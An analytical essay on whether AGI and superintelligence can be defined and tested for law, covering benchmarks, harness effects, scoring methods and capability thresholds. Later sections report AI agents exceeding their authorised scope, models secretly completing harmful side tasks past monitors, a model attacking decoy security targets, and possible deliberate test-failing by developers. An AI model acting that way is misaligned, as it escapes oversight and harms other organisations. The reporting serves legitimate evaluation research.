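- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but that rule is more complicated, and an examiner would mark 58 wrong. In the formula, an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so the simpler environment counts about a thousand times as much.

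The formula ranks familiar programs sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores close to zero because it earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment and does badly in the rest. A crude program that only tracks which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

The main drawback, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that nobody can compute K. To know an environment's complexity, one has to be sure that no program shorter than the one already found would produce it. Trying all the shorter programs won't settle this, because some will still be running after a day or a year and might yet produce the environment. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts incomputability as one of the definition's two major limitations. Researchers can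 approximate the measure, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

An approximation would still depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines changes each complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable machines. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a tester can make the score depend almost entirely on one environment, such as noughts and crosses, by choosing a machine on which that environment has a very short program and every other environment has a very long one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Nobody knows what a person would score, so a legislature that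 adopted the formula would not know where to set "human level".

### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet objects to most AI tests because they measure skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, so a high score need not show any general ability to reason. Chollet would instead measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, unless its developer had built in knowledge of card games.

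The ARC tests apply this idea. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of abstract visual puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in 2026, uses simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games require only very basic knowledge of the world, so memorised facts help little.

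To set a human baseline, the test's publisher had about 500 members of the public play the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An AI system that needs many more actions gets a lower score, because it needed more experience to learn the same thing. This fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can".

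The baseline leaves out players who failed to complete a level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent. A law that treated 100 percent as "human performance" would therefore require much more than an average person can do.

### One model, two scores

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two best scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The model was the same, but the harness, the software around it, was different. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how it handles a long record of past events. A language model needs a harness to play a game because some program has to show it each new screen and pass its moves back.

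ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and choose which to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own products. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model also could no longer see its oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public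 games rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent.

OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it has a reasonable point. The people who set the baseline didn't have to forget their plans after each move. But they had no notepad, so neither harness matches their conditions exactly. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairest way to compare companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It now publishes both results.

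If Congress defined AGI as a score of 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would qualify with the Provider Adapter harness and fall well short with the Standard one. If the threshold were 50 percent, the result with the Standard harness would depend on how much reasoning the model did before each move, since Astra scored 54.8 percent at "high" effort and 38.6 percent at "medium". With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to "none". For the percentage to mean anything, the law would also have to specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the budget and the set of games.

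Specifying a minimal harness would make the test consistent, but a company could then sell a system much more capable than the one the regulator had examined. Specifying the best available harness would avoid this problem, but a model might then qualify as AGI only because a third party had written better software for it. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

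Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole product, including any built-in tools, because testing the model alone reveals little about how the product will perform. The paper acknowledges that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This approach makes sense for a law about selling AI products, but it suits a ban on development less well. Someone who copied or stole the model could put it into a different harness, so a careful examiner would have to test it in several.

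Many journalists missed this difference and compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

### Percentiles of people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach in their levels of AGI. They grade a system on performance, meaning how it compares with people at a given task, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks at which it reaches that standard. The cut-offs for performance are percentiles:

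| Level | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal an unskilled person or do somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | Reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | Reach at least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | Reach at least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperform everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI". According to the adapted table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system has to reach the level's standard across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

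This leaves only two categories for breadth, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scheme for this and propose five degrees of generality instead. Suppose one system is competent at 60 tasks out of 100 and another at 95. An examiner has to put both in the same category or draw a line somewhere between them, and the levels include no rule for where to draw it.

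Researchers already report the scheme's results differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "competent" narrow AI and denied that they were AGI of any grade. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that systems of about 2024 reached "emerging AGI", the grade Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT. Companies with money at stake would have much stronger reasons to disagree about a system's grade.

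Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, have since proposed a more detailed framework, nearly twenty years after Legg's formula with Hutter. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

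An examiner would give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system that falls below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median in all ten to do well in many real situations.

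The earlier levels, though, compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the new framework compares it with a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The difference would be large for specialist knowledge, which the framework includes under memory. A system that knew slightly more medicine than a typical school-leaver would be above the median of the new sample but near the bottom of a sample of doctors.

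Beating the median in all ten faculties is also harder than being a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. They are related, so the real proportion is higher, but most people would probably still fail. Measurement error makes a legal test based on all ten less reliable. If a system passes each part nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent, it will pass all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Burnell and colleagues point out that generative AI can give very different results when it repeats the same task, so an examiner would have to test it many times and report the uncertainty.

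Nobody can apply the whole framework yet, because good tests are missing for several abilities, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. At the framework's launch, Google announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* and produced scores. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They chose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from the results of many mental tests. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow the theory in some way.

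They divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 percent. A system that masters all of them scores 100 percent and counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
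| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero for storing memories comes from everyday tests, such as asking the model to name someone it met yesterday or to summarize the ending of the user's draft novel from yesterday. Both models lost points on memory retrieval because they often made things up.

The score is based on tasks that anyone can set and grade by hand, so there is no fixed list of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a strength because an examiner can use the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different people may get different scores. A court couldn't accept that variation if the legal threshold were 80 percent and one examiner gave a system 78 and another gave it 82. Even the published figure for GPT-5 has varied slightly. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish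 Liability for AI Harms* gives it as 58 percent.

A perfect score also requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults have forgotten calculus, which is worth 2 percent, so they wouldn't get a perfect score.

Newer models don't seem to have official scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original scores. The 57 percent is therefore an old model's score, and current models could score much higher.

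### What an average can hide

Adding up the ten domain scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 90 percent in nine domains and 0 percent in the tenth. Its average is (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10, or 81 percent. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root of the product. The system's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

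If a statute drew the line at 80 percent, this system would be AGI under the first method and as far from AGI as possible under the second. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90 percent that can't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia and be much less useful than the total suggests. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this the main objection to their method. He argues that the abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a general system needs at least adequate performance in all of them. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

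score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains lower the result more. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, its limit is the geometric mean, and for very negative values the result is close to the lowest score. Fourati averages the result over all p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent.

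Fourati's numbers depend on how he treats zeros. A true zero would make GPT-5's geometric mean zero, but he replaces zeros with a very small positive number and reports 16 percent. The published result matches a replacement of one-millionth of full marks. One-thousandth would give about 31 percent, and one-billionth about 8 percent. None of these numbers measures anything GPT-5 can do, so any of them would be hard to defend in court.

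Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to the 18 percent that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because GPT-5.2 Pro soon reached 54.2 percent on that test, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. If that model still couldn't store long-term memories, its score on Fourati's measure would have stayed low, and the two numbers would no longer have been close.

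The geometric mean is awkward for a legislature because a small gain in a domain where a system scores zero can raise the mean sharply. If the system with one zero improves from 0 to 1 percent in that domain, its ordinary average rises from 81 to 81.1 percent, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to about 57 percent. A developer could stay far below a legal threshold by leaving out one ability, and a customer could then take the system over the threshold with a small addition, such as a basic memory.

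Which method is better depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to stop companies from advertising mediocre products as AGI, a strict method protects customers. But if it is meant to ban powerful systems, a strict method would exempt one that excels at nine things and is very poor at a tenth. The weights raise a similar question, since Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves it unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. A legislature would have to settle these questions in the statute or leave them to an agency.

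### How tests wear out

A test is useful only while some systems fail it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that in 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. By that September, Astra had an almost perfect score with one of the two harnesses. OpenAI also reported that Astra had reached the top of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

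Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. It had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it is now considering what its next test should measure.

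Researchers can replace a test with a harder one once systems pass it, but this works less well in law. If a statute named a particular test, its definition of AGI would depend on what seemed difficult when Congress enacted it. If an agency could replace the test whenever systems passed it, the standard might keep rising, and no system would ever qualify.

Some questions also have wrong answers in the key, and even FrontierMath has contained faulty problems. These errors matter most near the top of the scale. If 8 percent of a test's official answers are wrong, a system that gets everything right will score 92 percent and fall short of a legal threshold of 95 percent. A system that reaches 95 percent has probably seen some of the wrong answers before.

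A developer can inflate a model's score by training it on the test's questions, or on very similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes do this, and suggest rewording the questions to see whether performance drops. Burnell and colleagues prefer private questions and independent checks of the tasks and results. Private questions would be a problem in a criminal trial, because the defendant would want to see them and challenge any bad ones. The examiner could then no longer use them as a secret test.

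A ban on AGI would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat. Companies normally want high scores, so researchers guard against inflated ones. Under a ban, a company would want its model to fail. It could choose a poor harness, or train the model to make mistakes on anything that looked like the official test. A high score would still be fairly good evidence of ability, but a low one would show very little unless the examiner knew that the model had performed as well as it could.

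### Do human tests mean the same thing for machines?

Intelligence tests work partly because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, so a few hours of testing also give evidence about untested abilities. An employer who learns that an applicant is excellent at mathematics can assume that she will remember her manager's name the next day. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a profile no ordinary mathematician has. An examiner who had tested only its mathematics would have badly misjudged its other abilities.

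A system can also pass a test by using a different ability from the one being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide another weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may reread an enormous record of the conversation each time it replies. This can look like memory for an afternoon, but it takes a lot of computation and fails in work that lasts for weeks. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues note that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers online. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the right date, but it matters to an examiner who wants to predict what the system will do when it can't search.

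Some tasks that are hard for people are trivial for machines. Legg and Hutter give the example of exercises in memory and mental arithmetic, which appear in some human intelligence tests but are almost useless for judging whether a computer is intelligent. A test that included many of them would make every machine look more intelligent than it is.

Psychologists have been able to check that their tests predict something, such as how well children will do at school. The equivalent for machines would be evidence that a test score predicts performance in real work. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect this for their ten faculties, but say that researchers still have to demonstrate it. Such a score probably measures something, but without that evidence a legislature could be much less sure that it measures what the law is about.

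### What an examiner could show today

An examiner can already test for specific abilities. If a statute listed the tasks, the comparison group and the harness, an examiner could determine whether a system drafts contracts better than a typical lawyer. ARC-AGI-3 shows that researchers can measure how efficiently a system learns a small, unfamiliar game. Basic long-term memory is even easier to test, since the examiner can tell the system something on Monday and ask about it on Tuesday.

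Testing whether a system improves over six months in a job, as a new employee would, takes six months, and by then its developer may have replaced it. Tests of autonomy over long periods have the same problem. Breadth is difficult to test because, even if a system exceeds people in 80 of 100 listed domains, the test can't show that the list fairly represents "most domains". If Searle's Chinese room argument is right, no test of behaviour could establish that a system is strong AI.

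It is much easier to show that a system doesn't qualify than to show that it does. Burnell and colleagues say that if a system lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties, it clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. An examiner could therefore stop at the first serious failure, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban would have to show that the system succeeds in all ten.

### Testing above human level

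Superintelligence is harder to test for than AGI because people supply both the scores for comparison and the correct answers. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about one chance in 1,000 of including someone with a one-in-a-million talent. A system that beat 99 percent of the sample would still rank below about 2.5 million people in a population of 250 million adults. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample will cover the full range of human ability, and would want further scrutiny of any system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. An examiner could instead test the system against champions, as when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but covering "virtually all domains" would require finding the best people in hundreds of fields and persuading them to take part.

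Most exams also have a highest mark, so a score of 100 percent can't show whether a system is slightly or vastly better than people. Bostrom's definition requires superintelligence to exceed people "greatly". Open-ended measures help. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which gives some indication of how far ahead it was, at least of the typical player. But the statute would still have to specify how large a lead counts as "greatly".

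The hardest problem is marking the answers. Examiners can recognise superhuman work when it is easy to check, even if they couldn't have done it themselves. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, a program either runs or crashes, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. A plan for reforming a country's pensions can't be checked in these ways. If the plan is far cleverer than anything the examiners could produce, they may not be able to distinguish it from a persuasive bad one. The results would take decades to appear, and nobody could go back and try a rival plan.

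Bostrom's early definition included general wisdom and social skills, where this difficulty is greatest. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids it in principle, because the rewards come from the environment and no examiner has to judge the answers, but nobody can compute the formula. The first solid evidence of superintelligence would therefore probably come from mathematics, programming and games. A court would have to infer the system's ability in other domains from those results. That inference can be very unsafe, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories.

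## Do the thresholds fall where the danger begins?

Even a perfect test for AGI would be of little use to a regulator if systems became dangerous long before they passed it. Many people who favour regulating specific abilities expect this to happen. A system could be able to break into a bank's computers, for example, without being able to run a shop. Sarma and colleagues write that dangerous capabilities "may precede AGI under any definition", and give cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as areas where this could happen.

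People who want a general trigger mostly worry about a different harm, in which humans permanently lose control of AI. Aguirre traces this danger to a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which an examiner could miss by testing each ability separately. A threshold that is well placed for one harm could therefore be badly placed for the other.

### Dangerous abilities in models that may not be AGI

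On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer after the browser opened a single file. It also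 combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

These examples cover fewer systems than the "many" in OpenAI's threshold, and OpenAI graded its own model. But the result was against OpenAI's interests, because the company had to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to the model's strongest cyber features.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical designation when the company released Astra two days later. That day, Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

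Others doubted it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought the definition of AGI was too unstable for anyone to judge whether it had arrived. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Like Brockman, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

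Astra shows that people can agree on a dangerous ability, or at least test for it, while still arguing about AGI. Earlier models are better evidence that the ability came first, because if Brockman is right, Astra's ability and AGI arrived at about the same time. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. In a later interview, before Astra's release, Brockman said he was only "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. So by his own reckoning, OpenAI was treating models as High in cybersecurity before AGI arrived.

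Anthropic's findings are stronger evidence for the same point. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as having reached its CB-1 threshold, the point at which a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Yet in the same assessment, Anthropic found that the model was not close to replacing its own scientists and engineers. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on a test made from real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 percent.

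Opus 5.5 also fell short of CB-2, the threshold for developing new weapons. It produced few original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users without expertise didn't notice. A model with these weaknesses wouldn't meet any definition of AGI that requires expert performance at nearly all mental work. Anthropic also treats Claude Haiku 5.5 as CB-1, although it is a small, fast model for jobs such as summarising documents and an even less likely candidate for AGI.

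In its summary for another model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. The finding is therefore only that these models might give serious help to someone making a weapon.

OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra. On August 7, after a few days of test results, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This was useful because OpenAI had defined the level and could run more tests. If a company announced that it couldn't rule out AGI, nobody would know what to test next.

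### Jaggedness

AI systems improve unevenly, so they can gain dangerous abilities before they count as AGI. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 on the 100-point scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, but it did no better in three of the ten domains: storing long-term memories, retrieving them, and speed. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of the 30 points. Someone attacking a computer system needs good reasoning much more than the ability to remember the name of a person they met yesterday. A model can therefore become far better at cyberattacks while its weakest domains keep it below the threshold for AGI.

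Abilities can also be uneven within a single field. On one part of a biology test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than two of Anthropic's larger models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. This is a single result and may not mean much, but ranking the three models by general ability would have given the wrong order for the prediction task.

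Brockman expects AGI to still be "jagged", although he thinks it will be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. If he is right, a regulator could infer from a declaration of AGI that the system had reached a minimum level of ability on nearly all of these tasks, but would still have to find out where it was far above that minimum.

Biological design tools are an extreme case. These specialised programs propose proteins or genetic sequences with properties the user chooses. The same tool could help a researcher improve an enzyme or help someone else look for a more harmful toxin. It can't write a letter or book a flight, so it is far from AGI.

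Anthropic tests its general models on similar work. Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0 percent on a test of designing proteins that fit a description. Anthropic also limits the biology research that its strongest public models will help with, because some of it could do harm as well as good. An ability worth restricting in a general model seems unlikely to be safe in a program that does nothing else. Still, there is less evidence of danger from design tools than from models that can hack. Somebody has to make the molecule and test it in a laboratory, and an untrained person may not know what to ask the tool for.

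### What breadth and autonomy add

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that general AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests, with serious effects on other organisations, although no criminal had told them to. OpenAI now plans for severe cyber harm both from people misusing a model and from a model taking unauthorised actions by itself. Unauthorised actions are a danger during development as well as after release. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low".

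These incidents are the best evidence for people who want a general trigger. Skill at finding flaws explains how an agent could get into a system, but not why it went somewhere nobody had sent it. To go there, an agent has to work towards a goal over many steps and try methods nobody suggested, which a chess program can't do however well it plays.

More capable general models also seem better at avoiding detection. Anthropic tests whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing its assigned job. In one test, where the automated monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time and Haiku 5.5 only 6 percent. Part of the gap is because Haiku often declined to try. When monitors could read its reasoning, as they can in Anthropic's normal practice, Opus 5.5 almost never succeeded.

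Another result suggests that general ability is a poor guide to misbehaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that combined very hard tasks with tempting fake targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the fake targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. Astra is the more capable model, so a trigger based on general intelligence would have rated it the more dangerous of the two. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect limits, apparently without making it any less general.

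OpenAI ran this test itself, in a simulation and without its usual safeguards. Axios reports that OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which makes Astra's good behaviour somewhat less reassuring.

The other argument for a general trigger is that abilities may be dangerous in combinations nobody has foreseen. Keep the Future Human asks readers to imagine a crime syndicate with a full AGI that could hack, impersonate, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once, while keeping up with the police. A regulator could set a threshold for each of these abilities, but a model slightly below every threshold might still do great damage by using several together. Even a list of ten abilities has 1,013 combinations of two or more, and no examiner will test them all. A general trigger would make someone examine the whole system without having to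 guess which combination mattered.

This is a good argument for some kind of general trigger, but a much weaker one for using AGI as that trigger. The agents that exceeded their scope in 2026 ran on models that were doubtful cases of AGI at best, so a law that applied only to AGI might not have covered them. The EU's category of general-purpose AI models is broad enough and doesn't require comparing them with humans.

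AGI would be a better trigger if a lasting loss of control required nearly the full range of human abilities. To stay out of human control for years, a system might have to earn money, persuade officials and keep its own computers running, and a serious weakness in any one of these could stop it. This is plausible, but the incidents of 2026 can't show whether it is true, because people regained control.

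### Four systems and one trigger

The table sorts systems by whether they are general and whether they are dangerous. A system counts as dangerous if, without safeguards, it could contribute to harm on the scale covered by the companies' safety frameworks.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4 |
| **Narrow** | The most capable biological design tools | Chess programs |

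The dangerous column includes Opus 5.5 because of Anthropic's cautious CB-1 finding, and the design tools because of what they might help an expert do. GPT-4, from 2023, could write about almost anything, but nobody has shown that it gave much help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe.

A law with a low bar for AGI, such as the level of an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, would cover both general models, which is right for Opus 5.5 but wrong for GPT-4. A law with a high bar, such as the level of top experts at nearly all mental work, would exclude both, which is right for GPT-4 but wrong for Opus 5.5. Neither law would cover chess programs, which is correct, or the biological design tools, which is a mistake.

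A legislature could set the threshold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5. That would classify both general models correctly, but the legislature would know where to set it only if someone had already tested models for dangerous abilities. The design tools would still need a separate rule, because a program that does one thing isn't AGI by any definition.

A capability threshold for biology could classify all four correctly if the tests were good enough. It would make mistakes on systems that aren't in the table, such as a broad agent that has none of the listed abilities but still evades its operators' control.

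Capability thresholds can be in the wrong place too. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So a model can be seriously dangerous while still below the threshold for new weapons. In an outside review of the later decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Automated tests would be easier to repeat for every new model, but they may not show whether a model can replace a rare expert.

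### The AI effect

People often stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which is known as the AI effect. Chess is the usual example. People long thought that playing it well took great intelligence, but after computers began to beat the champions, many decided that chess was mostly calculation.

The AI effect could move a law's threshold for AGI further away as systems improve. Suppose a statute covers any system that can do most of the tasks that require intelligence, and experts agree on 100 such tasks. One system can do 40 of them. A better one can do the same 40 and another 20, which should be enough to qualify. But by then software has been doing the first 40 tasks for years, and the experts no longer think they require intelligence. The better system can do only 20 of the remaining 60 tasks, so it scores 33 percent, lower than the older system's 40 percent.

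If the AI effect shaped the legal meaning of AGI, the threshold could rise too quickly and the law would cover too little. The export controls that Maas describes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* had the opposite problem. The government kept raising the threshold, but too slowly to keep pace with faster computers, so the controls covered more and more ordinary machines.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of already moving the goalposts for AGI outward. Its example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues used. According to Forrester, he then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

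Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the definition of AGI has instead become weaker. They write that it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, but people now use it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a lot of paid work. Huang's definition in an earlier interview was weaker still. R&D World reports that he said AGI had already arrived, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

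Both kinds of drift can happen at once, because different people gain from them. A company that wants to advertise AGI benefits from a low bar. If the law put heavy duties on AGI, the same company would want a high bar, and its lawyers could borrow the critics' arguments. They could point to something that Walsh's eight-year-old can do and the system can't. AI systems' abilities are so uneven that the lawyers could probably keep finding such examples for years.

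The AI effect is less of a problem for capability thresholds. A break-in at a bank's computers still counts as a break-in when a machine does it. But companies can change the wording of their own thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic changed it to require that a model could replace world-leading specialists in developing new weapons from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, although the new wording seems harder to meet.

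### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could answer much of this question without agreeing on what AGI is. They could score several dozen models for general ability and for each dangerous ability on a list, then check which kind of score better predicts unauthorised behaviour in tests like OpenAI's. Two pairs of models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the comparison of Sol with Astra suggests that general ability predicts such behaviour poorly, and Anthropic's comparison of Haiku with Opus suggests that general ability helps a model hide what it is doing.

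To test the argument about combinations, researchers could take models below every capability threshold and give skilled testers a few weeks to try to get them to carry out a complete simulated attack. If the testers often succeeded, lists of separate abilities would be inadequate. If they succeeded only with models about to cross a threshold, a list would be good enough for that kind of attack.

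Another experiment would be to train a broadly capable agent with as little knowledge of hacking as possible and test whether it still exceeded its authorised scope. If it did, breadth and autonomy would be dangerous even without hacking skills, which are among the abilities regulators worry about most.

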